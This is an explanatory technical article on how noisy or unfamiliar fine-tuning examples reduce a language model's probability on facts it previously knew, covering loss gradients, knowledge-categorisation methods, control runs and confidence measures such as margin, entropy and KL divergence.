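# How noisy fine-tuning data changes a language model's confidence in facts it already knew

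## What fine-tuning does and what counts as noise

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Companies and researchers use it to make a model follow instructions, adapt it to a field such as law or medicine, or add new information. Each training example pairs a prompt with a target answer, and often some of the targets are wrong because annotators make mistakes, software matches questions with the wrong answers, or web pages repeat false claims.

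Flawed fine-tuning examples can also lower a model's confidence in facts they don't cover. For example, a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 as the capital of France might give it only 0.6 after fine-tuning on flawed answers about other subjects. It would still answer "Paris", so a test that counts correct answers would show no change, even though the model is now closer to an error.

### How a model answers a factual question

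A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If $u_w$ is the logit of token $w$, its probability is

$$p_w = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_v e^{u_v}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a case with only four candidate words to continue the phrase "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Under greedy decoding, where the model always produces the most probable token, the next word is "all". Under random sampling, where it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, "the" would come up about a third of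 the time.

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because the probabilities sum to 1, a token can lose probability when another token's logit rises, even if its own logit stays the same.

Researchers who test factual knowledge usually break a fact into a subject, a relation and an answer. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses questions built from such triplets in Wikipedia. For example, the subject France and the relation "capital" give a question whose answer is "Paris". The model answers using weights that produce a high probability for the right tokens given the question, not a table with a row for France. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) assumes that facts which appear often in the training text have a stronger link between subject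 and answer, so the model gives the answer's tokens a higher probability.

Many answers are several tokens long. A model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* may first produce "Charles" and then, with "Charles" added to the text, "Darwin". The answer probability is the probability the model gives to the correct answer's tokens after the question. It is the product of the probabilities at each step, so if "Charles" has a probability of 0.8 and "Darwin" then has a probability of 0.95, the answer probability is 0.76.

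### How fine-tuning changes the model

Language models learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss. At a single position, the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the next token in the training text. It depends only on $p$, not on whether the text is true. In the four-word example, the loss is about 0.8 if the text continues with "all" and about 2.5 if it continues with "that".

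For a target token $y$, the loss in terms of the logits $u$ is $-u_y + \log \sum_v e^{u_v}$. Its derivative with respect to the logit of any token $w$ is $p_w$, the token's probability, less 1 if $w$ is the target. A training step therefore pushes the target's logit up in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and pushes every other logit down in proportion to that token's probability. The push is almost zero when the target already has a probability of 0.99, and nearly as large as possible when its probability is 0.01. The training algorithm turns these pushes into changes to the weights, which can also alter the answers to other questions because every prompt passes through the same weights. Interference is a change to one stored fact caused by training on a different example.

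Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to prompts with target answers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective for a collection $\mathcal{Z}$ of prompts $x$ and answers $y$ as

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{Z}} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$\Phi$ is the model's weights, and the inner sum runs over the tokens of the answer, each predicted from the prompt and the earlier target tokens. The prompt's own tokens add nothing to the loss. Training therefore teaches a wrong answer directly, while a misspelled question only changes the context in which the model learns the answer.

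Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, which means 175 billion numbers for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a layer's $d \times k$ weight matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues cut GPT-3's trainable weights to as little as 0.01% of the total.

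LoRA restricts the form of the update, but the product $BA$ acts on every input that passes through the layer, including questions that were not in the training data. Subtracting $BA$ restores the original matrix. A LoRA-tuned model can therefore give wrong answers to questions that its frozen weights alone would answer correctly.

### From catastrophic interference to CapTrack

Researchers ran into this problem decades before large language models. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 sums that add one to a single digit, in either order, until it had learned them all. They then trained it on the 17 sums that involve two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the new ones, to 1% after five more trials, and to zero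 by 15 trials. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually, so McCloskey and Cohen called the network's failure catastrophic interference.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in other networks. The networks also failed to improve steadily at telling studied items from new ones as learning went on, and sometimes got worse.

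French attributed the interference to the network's single set of shared weights. Sharing weights lets a network generalise from one case to similar ones, but it also means that a change made for one case affects others. The more the internal representations of old and new items overlap, the worse the interference. The review also describes an early dispute about how to measure forgetting. The first studies counted an item as forgotten if any output strayed too far from its learned value. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead timed relearning, and found that networks that failed the first test completely could often recover the old items very quickly. Later work showed that some lost items could not be recovered so easily.

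Pretraining only partly protects language models from catastrophic interference. In an early study, McRae and Hetherington reported that this interference disappeared when a network had first trained on random samples from a highly structured domain. Their result might have applied to language models, since language is structured and pretraining takes an enormous sample of it. According to *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), researchers first developed remedies in continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another; elastic weight consolidation, which limits changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, dates from 2017. Later studies of language models mostly compared factual or task accuracy before and after further training.

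CapTrack assesses forgetting more broadly, defining it as any systematic drift from the starting model that harms its capabilities, default behaviour or reliability in carrying out instructions. Its 28 benchmarks fall into three groups. CAN covers what a model can do under ideal prompting, including factual recall. WILL covers what it does by default, such as refusing or writing at length. HOW covers following formats, using tools and keeping track of a conversation. Scores are percentage changes from the model before training. A loss under 1% counts as no forgetting, and one over 20% counts as catastrophic. The word "catastrophic" referred to much more severe forgetting in 1989.

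Thede and colleagues tested seven models of up to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions did much more damage than direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Under matched conditions, the average losses were 12.7% and 2.7% respectively. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on a general knowledge test but lost 16.4% in multilingual robustness.

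These training mixtures were curated, so a drop after fine-tuning is not in itself evidence that bad examples caused it. Separating the effect of noise from the effect of fine-tuning requires a control run with the same fine-tuning but without the noise. CapTrack's knowledge score is also too coarse to track confidence in individual facts. It averages accuracy over questions, so newly correct answers can cancel newly wrong ones, and an answer that stays correct but becomes less probable does not change the score.

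### What makes an example noisy

People use "noisy data" for examples that have little in common. The pairs below show four kinds.

| Kind of example | Question | Target answer | Is the target true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label error | What is the capital of France? | Lima | No, and other wrong targets follow no pattern |
| Consistent falsehood | What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney | No, and many examples repeat the claim |
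| Unfamiliar fact | What is the county seat of Loving County, Texas? | Mentone | Yes, but the model could not produce it before |
| Typing or grammar error | Waht are the captial of France? | Paris | Yes; only the question is faulty |

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares wrong answers with typing and grammar errors. For a reading-comprehension task, the researchers replaced some correct answers with answers drawn at random from elsewhere in the training pool. In separate runs, they added typing errors to about 10% of the input words or swapped forms such as "is" and "are". With 40% of examples corrupted, random answers lowered a small Qwen2 model's score from 68.0 to 49.7. Its score was slightly higher than in the clean run with typing errors (69.6) and grammar errors (70.6).

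Individual scores in the study should be read with caution. A Llama-2 model did worse with 30% random answers (52.2) than with 40% (73.9), which the amount of noise doesn't easily explain. Wrong targets still did the most harm overall, as expected from the form of the loss. But the reading task supplies a passage containing the answer, so the scores measure damage to the trained skill, not to facts stored in the weights.

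Random errors and consistent falsehoods push a model toward different probabilities, even when the share of wrong targets is the same. Suppose a question appears ten times, six times with the target "Paris". Cross-entropy for that question is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the targets. If the other four examples give four different wrong cities, the best fit is 0.6 for "Paris" and 0.1 for each rival. If all four give "Lyon", the best fit is 0.6 for "Paris" and 0.4 for "Lyon". The margin is the log probability of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival. It is about 1.8 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. If eight of the ten targets were "Lyon", a model that fitted the data perfectly would give the wrong answer.

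Unfamiliar facts fit the ordinary meaning of noise least well. A person checking the data would keep the Mentone example, because an atlas confirms it. But the loss depends on the probability that the model gives to the target, not on whether the target is true. Before training, that probability is low for "Mentone", just as it is for "Lima" as the capital of France. Both examples produce a large push on the logits, and the model's existing knowledge doesn't supply either answer, so the quickest way to reduce the loss is to memorise each prompt with its target.

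To learn "Lima", the model has to lower the probability of a correct answer it strongly favors, while for Loving County it may not strongly favor any answer. But training on true facts can also disrupt what a model already knows if those facts are unfamiliar to it. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of known and unfamiliar facts, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on held-out facts that the models had answered reliably before. Accuracy stayed stable when they left out the unfamiliar facts. Whether a fact is unfamiliar depends on the model, so the same row of data can be harmless for a large model and disruptive for a small one.

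### Changed answers, weaker answers and confident errors

Researchers often use "forgetting" or "losing confidence" to describe quite different results. The most visible is a changed answer. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed 43 pairs from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue that gives each gene function a term and an identifier. The model had matched all 43 correctly before fine-tuning. During training, it gave a wrong identifier for 24 of them (56%), and errors were more likely for pairs left out of the training data. The sample is small, and identifiers are arbitrary strings, which are probably easier to disturb than a fact like the capital of France. A changed answer also doesn't prove that the knowledge was erased. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) stresses that the information behind a lost answer may survive inside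 the model.

The probability of the correct answer can fall well before the model's top answer changes. In the four-word example, raising the logit of "the" from 0.9 to 1.1 cuts the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.41, but "all" is still the greedy choice. At 1.3, "the" becomes the greedy choice, with a probability of 0.42 against 0.38 for "all". Greedy decoding would show no damage after the first step and complete failure after the second, although the logit rose by the same amount each time. Users who sample from the model would already get more wrong answers after the first step.

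The probability a model gives a fact before fine-tuning is a baseline for measuring any drop, but a poor predictor of how large the drop will be. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) tracked facts the model had learned in pretraining and facts that researchers had written into its weights with an editing method called ROME. The edited facts began with a probability above 99% on the first answer token, compared with around 60% for the pretrained facts. During further training, the edited facts faded quickly while the pretrained facts held fairly steady.

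The remaining outcome is a confident error. When the correct answer loses probability, other answers gain it. The probability may spread over many alternatives, which raises the entropy (a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are), or it may gather on one wrong answer, leaving the model as sure of "Sydney" as it once was of "Canberra". The average probability on the correct answer does not distinguish these cases, but the difference matters because a user or a program can treat a spread-out distribution as a warning. Confidence is also an unreliable guide to which training examples are bad. Many filters for noisy data are based on the assumption that a network is slow to memorise wrong labels and so gives them low confidence at first. *Noise-Robust Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Language Models via External Guidance* (2023) finds that pretrained models give noisy examples high confidence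 even early in fine-tuning.

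## Measuring the change in confidence

To show that noisy data lowered a model's confidence, an experimenter has to measure confidence in the same facts in three models: the original, one fine-tuned with the noise, and one fine-tuned without it. Before any fine-tuning, the experimenter tests which facts the original model knows.

### Establishing what the model knew

Asking a model a question once is a poor test of whether it knows the answer. A pretrained model that hasn't learned to follow instructions needs a few solved examples before the question, and its answer can change with the choice of examples. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) therefore asked each question many times in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using a method they named SliCK (sampling-based categorization of knowledge).

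The model answered each question under ten random prompts, each with four solved examples of the same relation. For instance, "What kind of work does Ron Konopka do?" came after four answered questions about other people's work. For each prompt, the model gave one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes 170 answers per question. The temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a value of 0.5 doubles the gaps between them and favors the top answer more than sampling at a temperature of 1 does.

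The share of correct answers gives an estimate of $P_{\text{Correct}}(q, a; M, T)$, the chance that model $M$ produces the correct answer $a$ to question $q$ at temperature $T$. Greedy decoding counts as $T = 0$. Two such estimates place each fact in one of four categories:

| Category | Greedy answers ($T = 0$) | Sampled answers ($T = 0.5$) | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not used | 24% |
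| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not used | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

The shares are for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from Wikidata. For the training questions alone, the shares are 24, 25, 17 and 34%. The capital of Toledo District, in Belize, was a MaybeKnown fact because the model's greedy answer was correct (Punta Gorda) with some prompts and wrong (Belmopan) with others.

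Gekhman and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. When they checked 100 rejected answers by hand, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases, and four were more or less specific than the reference. The method therefore slightly understates what a model knows. The Unknown label was reliable, since models fine-tuned on other facts answered at most 3.2% of Unknown test questions correctly. It was less reliable when the researchers used fewer than ten prompts or switched to P(True), a method that needs less computation. P(True) shows the model a proposed answer and measures the probability that the model labels it true. The researchers describe their comparison with P(True) as preliminary.

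Sorting the full dataset with SliCK took more than 15 million model runs. Kaplan and colleagues used a variant with 20 runs per question and three solved examples in each run. They kept only the HighlyKnown and Unknown facts.

A study of lost confidence needs HighlyKnown facts, since a model that never gives the right answer under greedy decoding has little confidence in it to lose. But a fact can pass all ten greedy tests whether the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 or 0.99, so the experimenter also has to record the probabilities.

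HighlyKnown facts are also unevenly spread across relations. Of the training questions that Gekhman and colleagues classed as HighlyKnown, 72% came from three of the twelve relations: which country a place is in, which country something was created in, and what a place's capital is. Only 3% of the questions about where a person was educated were HighlyKnown, and more than half were Unknown. If the noisy examples and the held-out facts come from different relations, a comparison between them mixes the effect of the noise with the effect of the subject matter. Gekhman and colleagues kept the mix of relations the same in all the training sets they compared.

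### Held-out facts and control runs

The next step is to divide the known facts into training facts, which teach the model the question format, and held-out facts, which are used only to measure damage. Kaplan and colleagues trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unfamiliar facts, and took their held-out facts from a separate split that covered the same relations.

The held-out facts should share no subjects or answers with the training data. If a model is fine-tuned on the consistent falsehood that Sydney is the capital of Australia, asking it for Australia's capital tests whether it learned the falsehood. A test for interference needs a fact outside the training data, such as the capital of Canada. Gekhman and colleagues removed every training example whose subject or answer also appeared in their test set.

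A complete experiment then has four parts:

- the untouched model
- a clean control run
- noisy runs at several noise rates
- repeats of every training run with different random seeds, which change such things as the order of the examples

Without repeated fine-tuning runs, an odd result is hard to interpret. The Llama-2 model did worse with 30% random answers than with 40%, but this may be due to chance. Testing more facts doesn't solve this, because all the facts in one run are tested on the same weights, so the same chance variation affects them all.

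The right control run depends on the type of noise. For random label errors and consistent falsehoods, the control run can use the same questions with correct answers, which keeps the number of examples and training steps the same. An unfamiliar fact has no wrong answer to correct, so the experimenter has to delete it or replace it with a known fact. Gekhman and colleagues first kept the size of the dataset fixed, so adding unfamiliar facts meant removing known ones, and a fall in accuracy could have come from either change. They then trained again on the known facts alone. This better isolates the effect of the unfamiliar facts, but a smaller dataset means fewer training steps per pass, so a careful experimenter would also match the number of steps.

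Researchers can also control what a model knows by teaching it facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) uses an invented dataset that no model has seen. The researchers continued pretraining on part of it, so the model knew those facts but not the rest. They kept some of the newly taught facts out of all later training and compared accuracy on them with and without unknown facts in the fine-tuning data. This removes the doubt about what the model knew, but recently taught facts may be more fragile than facts from pretraining, as the rapid fading of edited facts suggests. The researchers also tested real facts from EntityQuestions, which partly answers this concern. Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts because giving a real person a fake birthplace may contradict something the model knows, which makes the example a falsehood and not a new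 fact.

For a single held-out fact, the effect of the noise is

$$\Delta_{\text{noise}} = \log p_{\text{noisy}} - \log p_{\text{clean}}$$

where $p$ is the answer probability after each run. The untouched model doesn't appear in this formula, but it shows how much fine-tuning changed the fact overall. Suppose clean fine-tuning raises the average log probability of correct answers by 0.20, and noisy fine-tuning raises it by 0.05. The noisy model is more confident than the original, yet the noise has still cost it 0.15.

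The clean control also removes a selection effect. Some facts pass the SliCK test partly by luck, so even the untouched model would do slightly worse on them with new prompts. Both fine-tuned models are tested on the same facts, so this expected drop cancels in the comparison between them.

The size of the reported damage can depend on the baseline. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses, its accuracy on held-out facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. The highest accuracy in any of their runs was 86.9%, above the starting accuracy because early training improves how a model answers questions. The loss was about 2.5 points from the start but 7.4 points from the peak. Saving copies of the model throughout training lets an experimenter report both.

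Comparisons should also be paired, fact by fact. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained seven models on reading-comprehension questions in Arabic dialects and tested them in other languages. One model with 8 billion parameters went from 43 to 45 correct answers on 100 questions in Amharic. It had gained nine correct answers and lost seven. If $b$ answers out of $n$ become wrong and $c$ become right, the standard error of the net change is

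$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b + c) - \frac{(c - b)^2}{n}}$$

The standard error here is 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from −5.8 to +9.8 points. A test of 100 questions is too small to detect modest damage by measuring accuracy. Measuring probabilities usually takes fewer questions, because every fact contributes a measured change even when the model's answer stays the same.

### The probability of the correct answer

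"Answer probability" can mean at least four numbers. The simplest is the probability of the answer's first token. It takes one run of the model to compute, but it includes every answer that starts with that token. If a model's answer for the author of *The Origin of Species* changes from "Charles Darwin" to "Charles Lyell", the first-token probability may stay the same.

The probability of the whole answer, 0.76 for "Charles Darwin" in the earlier example, does reflect such a change. If fine-tuning cuts the probability of "Darwin" after "Charles" from 0.95 to 0.5, the whole-answer probability falls to 0.40. This is the most direct measure, but it makes long answers look less certain than short ones, since each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1.

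Averaging over the length corrects for that. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, score a candidate answer $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ to question $q$ by its mean log probability per token:

$$\lambda_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

The exponential of the average log probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.87 for "Charles Darwin" before the change and 0.63 after it. Averaging over length helps when comparing different facts, but it makes damage in long answers look smaller. If one token in a ten-token name becomes less likely, the average log probability falls by only a tenth of the drop in that token's log probability.

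The fourth number is the total probability of all accepted forms of the answer, such as "Darwin", "Charles Darwin" and "Charles Robert Darwin". Fine-tuning on short answers can move probability from "Charles Darwin" to "Darwin", which would look like lost confidence if the experimenter scored only "Charles Darwin". Adding the probabilities fixes this, as long as each form includes the token that ends the answer. Otherwise the probability of "New York" would include that of "New York City", and the sum would count "New York City" twice. No list of aliases is complete, so the sum can still miss correct answers.

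All four numbers also depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured this effect in five open models on four sets of questions by changing only the prompt and keeping each answer fixed. The mean length-averaged probability was 0.149 when the answer followed a plain question and 0.732 when the same answer followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The models received no training between the two measurements. The wording of the instruction accounted for most of the difference in how well the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's turn to the model's turn made little difference.

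An experimenter who changes the prompt between the before and after tests could therefore measure a large change in confidence that has nothing to do with fine-tuning. The prompt, the chat formatting and even the space before the answer must stay the same. Kim and Kang also found that one of their models gave different scores when they padded several inputs to the same length and ran them together, so they scored its answers one at a time. They recommend measuring the probability in the prompt where it will be used and publishing that prompt in full. Testing a second prompt that differs from the fine-tuning format helps show whether a change is limited to that format.

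### Margin, rank, entropy and KL divergence

The remaining measures compare the correct answer with the alternatives. To see how these measures differ, suppose a model has only three possible tokens for answering "What is the capital of Australia?", and noisy fine-tuning changes the logits for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne from 4, 2 and 1 to 3.2, 2.9 and 1.1. The softmax probabilities then change from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.54, 0.40 and 0.07.

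| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | Canberra | Canberra |
| Rank of Canberra | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of Canberra | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Margin over Sydney | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Entropy, in nats | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Correct samples at temperature 1 | 84% | 54% |
| Correct samples at temperature 0.5 | 98% | 64% |
| Probability of Canberra when Melbourne is the only other option | 0.95 | 0.89 |

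The margin shows how close the model is to changing its answer. Canberra's probability has fallen by about a third, but its lead over Sydney has fallen by 85%, and another shift of 0.3 would produce a tie. Kaplan and colleagues use a simplified model of memory to predict that, under the same disturbance, answers with a smaller margin are more likely to change.

A large margin doesn't guarantee that the correct answer has a high probability. If Canberra had a probability of 0.2 and 80 other cities had 0.01 each, the margin would be 3.0, higher than in the "before" column, but random sampling would still give a wrong answer four times out of five. Wei and colleagues compare the correct answer with one fixed alternative, such as Africa against Asia for a question about Kenya. This makes measurements easy to compare, but it misses any other wrong answer that gains probability during training.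 To catch such an answer, the strongest rival has to be identified again after each run.

Rank is the correct token's position when all tokens are sorted from most to least probable. It is too coarse to detect the change in the example. It becomes useful once the greedy answer is wrong, because it shows whether the correct token is second or two-thousandth.

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

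$$H(p) = -\sum_w p_w \log p_w$$

Entropy is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms; one bit is about 0.69 nats. Entropy rose in the example because Sydney's probability moved closer to Canberra's. But entropy doesn't depend on which answer is correct. If fine-tuning had swapped the logits of Canberra and Sydney, the model would confidently give the wrong answer and the entropy would still be 0.52.

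KL divergence compares the whole distribution before training, $p$, with the one after it, $q$:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p_w \log \frac{p_w}{q_w}$$

The KL divergence in the example is about 0.22 nats. It would be 1.46 nats for the swapped logits, so it detects the confident error that entropy does not. Reversing the order of the two distributions in the example changes the value to about 0.28 nats. The version above is most sensitive to a loss of probability on an answer the model used to favor, and the reversed version to a gain on an answer that used to be very unlikely.

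A high KL divergence doesn't always mean that fine-tuning has harmed the model. If a model learns to begin its answers with "The capital is", its output distribution will differ greatly from the original even though it hasn't lost any facts. The clean control run shows how much of the divergence comes from learning the format.

### Multiple-choice and sampled answers

A multiple-choice test gives the model a short list of answers and divides the probability among them. This removes differences in wording, and it let Haj Ahmed and colleagues score each option from a single token, the digit 1, 2, 3 or 4. But the result depends on which answers are listed. In the Canberra example, a test offering only Canberra and Melbourne would show a fall from 0.95 to 0.89 and miss most of the damage, because most of the lost probability went to Sydney. Multiple-choice and open answers can also differ for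 reasons related to access to stored facts, which a later section covers.

Sampled accuracy is the share of correct answers when the model answers the same question many times. It works with models whose token probabilities are not public, and a good grader can accept any correct wording. The temperature has to stay fixed, as the two rows in the table show. Sampling also adds random error. If the true share is 64%, the standard error is 12 percentage points with 16 independent samples and about 4 with 160.

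Answer probabilities can be a poor measure of confidence for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Haj Ahmed and colleagues measured these probabilities in several models after the reasoning and found almost no uncertainty left. In DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, the entropy of the answer probabilities fell to 0.001 bits out of a possible 2, but the average probability of the correct option rose by only 0.02. The reasoning often stated an answer outright, so the model was mostly repeating that answer when it chose a digit. An experimenter can instead sample complete responses, including the reasoning, and count how often the final answer is correct.

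### How ordinary fine-tuning moves confidence scores

Fine-tuning can change how well confidence scores track output quality even when nobody has added noise to the data. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models on translation, reading comprehension and mathematics, and tracked 12 confidence scores, which gave 216 combinations of model, task and score. To test whether outputs with higher scores were also better, the researchers discarded outputs in order, starting with the least confident, and measured how much the average quality of the rest improved. The scores became less useful in 112 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and more useful in 104 (47 significant). Nothing about the original model predicted whether a score would become more or less useful.

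The average log probability of the models' outputs tended to rise from one pass through the data to the next, whether or not their quality improved. It rose in 51% to 68% of cases, depending on the model and task. For Llama 3.1 on reading comprehension, confidence rose without any gain in quality in 45% of cases and with a gain in only 8%. In a separate test on common misconceptions, a model first answered correctly that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a rescaled confidence of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a confidence of 0.70.

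These scores describe whatever answer the model produces, and that answer can change during training. The average score can therefore rise while the probability of correct answers falls. If the Canberra model switched its answer to Sydney and gave it a probability of 0.9, its output would look more confident than before. To measure lost knowledge, an experimenter has to score the same correct answer each time.

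The researchers suggest that fine-tuning concentrates probability on outputs that resemble the training data. In reading comprehension and mathematics, they found a small but statistically significant link between confidence and similarity to the training examples. Increasing the training data from 100 to 2,000 examples significantly changed how useful the scores were in 31 of the 216 combinations, compared with 13 when every run had 2,500 training steps. Matching the number of steps therefore removes some, but not all, of the difference between two runs.

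Haj Ahmed and colleagues found a case where confidence fell instead. They used rank-32 LoRA to train the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 4,800 Arabic examples. Across six other languages, the entropy over the four answer options rose by an average of 0.42 bits, and the gap between the two most probable options shrank by 0.17. Yet the average probability of the correct option fell by only 0.01, and accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points. In Amharic, where the model had answered only 37 of 100 questions correctly, entropy rose by 1.05 bits and the probability of the correct option rose by 0.01.

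Averages like these can hide two opposite changes. Spreading probability more evenly across the options lowers the correct option's probability on questions the model had answered correctly, but raises it on questions where the model had been confidently wrong. An experiment that tested only held-out known facts would mainly measure the first effect.

The same data and settings made other models more confident. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, started with an accuracy of 45%. After training, its entropy fell by 0.34 bits, and its average probability for the correct option rose by 0.29. The researchers attribute most of the gain to learning the answer format. As in the earlier reading-comprehension study, the passages contained the answers, so these results are weak evidence about facts stored in the weights.

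### Why different signs of confidence disagree

An experimenter can also ask a model how sure it is, or train a probe, a small classifier that makes predictions from the model's internal activity. Neither can replace token probability, because the three measure different things. Token probability is how likely the model is to produce a given piece of text next. Stated confidence is text the model has learned to produce. A probe shows what information a classifier can extract from the model's internal activity, whether or not the model uses it.

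Stated confidence is often the least informative measure. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Probes on the same questions still separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. If a model already states near-maximum confidence, the probability it assigns to an answer could fall a lot without any change in its stated confidence.

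Wording also affects stated confidence. When Kim and Kang asked models to rate given answers, the models gave the standard form of a correct name 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form, but only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong answer. Switching to another accepted form therefore lowered confidence more than switching to a wrong answer did.

Models may work out their stated confidence separately from the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines the last token before the answer, where the model's internal state directly produces the probabilities of the first answer token. If stated confidence were a report of those probabilities, changing the state there should change it, but the paper found no such causal effect. It found a stronger signal just after the answer, which suggests that after writing the answer, the model assesses how well it fits the question.

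*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also examined the point just before the answer, in Gemma 3 27B, after the model had read the answer options. Probes there explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a calibrated confidence score. The two predictions were largely independent, so the two measures seem to capture different parts of what the model represents internally. These results don't necessarily conflict, since a probe can detect information at a point where changing it doesn't affect what the model later states.

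A probe can be much more accurate than the model's own answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) asked a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to judge whether arguments were valid. The model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions in a balanced test and so scored 50%. A probe trained on its internal states was right 89.8% of the time, even on forms of argument it had not seen. The task tested logic rather than factual recall.

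Fine-tuning can also weaken the link between confidence and correctness. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 trivia questions and tested it on 1,000 others. They asked the model whether it could answer each question, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The AUROC of this self-judgment fell from 0.688 to 0.519, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the AUROC of the answer's probability fell from 0.730 to 0.541. Accuracy also dropped, from 67.2% to 54.6%.

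Part of the reason may be that the model recalls facts and judges its own answers in different layers. Fu and colleagues found the strongest signal for self-judgment about two-thirds of the way through the layers, while earlier work had placed factual associations about a third of the way through. Training on facts changed the earlier layers more, and training on self-judgment changed the later ones more. So a model's answers can change without a matching change in how it judges them.

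A confidence measure that has to be trained can also go out of date. Fu and colleagues trained an add-on to judge whether the model could answer a question, then updated the model's knowledge twice more. The original add-on's AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754, while versions retrained after each update stayed near 0.80. An experimenter who applies an old measure to a fine-tuned model could mistake the measure's worse performance for lost knowledge. Retraining the measure avoids that error, but the new version must then be tested separately on facts it did not see in training.

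## Why training on one example changes the probability of another fact

Training on one question can change the probability of the answer to another. The size of the change depends on the model's error on the trained question, how similarly it uses its weights for the two questions, and how confident it already was in the other answer.

### The error on the trained example

For a target token $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss $L$ on the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the target:

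$$g_w = \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_w} = p_w - \mathbf{1}[w = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. The entries of $g$ add up to zero, so the upward push on the target equals the total downward push on all the other tokens.

The length of the gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) measures how strong the whole push is. The table compares three training examples, each with 101 candidate answers.

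| Training example | Prediction before the step | Push on the target | Largest push on another answer | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France: Paris | Paris 0.9, the others 0.001 each | +0.1 | −0.001 | 0.10 |
| Capital of France: Lima | Paris 0.9, the others 0.001 each | +0.999 | −0.9, on Paris | 1.34 |
| County seat of Loving County: Mentone | About 0.01 for every answer | +0.99 | −0.01 | 1.00 |

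The wrong target for France produces a gradient 13 times as long as the right target does, close to the maximum length of 1.41. The unfamiliar fact also produces a long gradient, but its downward push is spread thinly over 100 answers. When the target contradicts a confident prediction, the gradient also pushes down hard on the one answer the model favored. Some training methods use this difference by weighting examples by the entropy of the prediction, as a later section explains.

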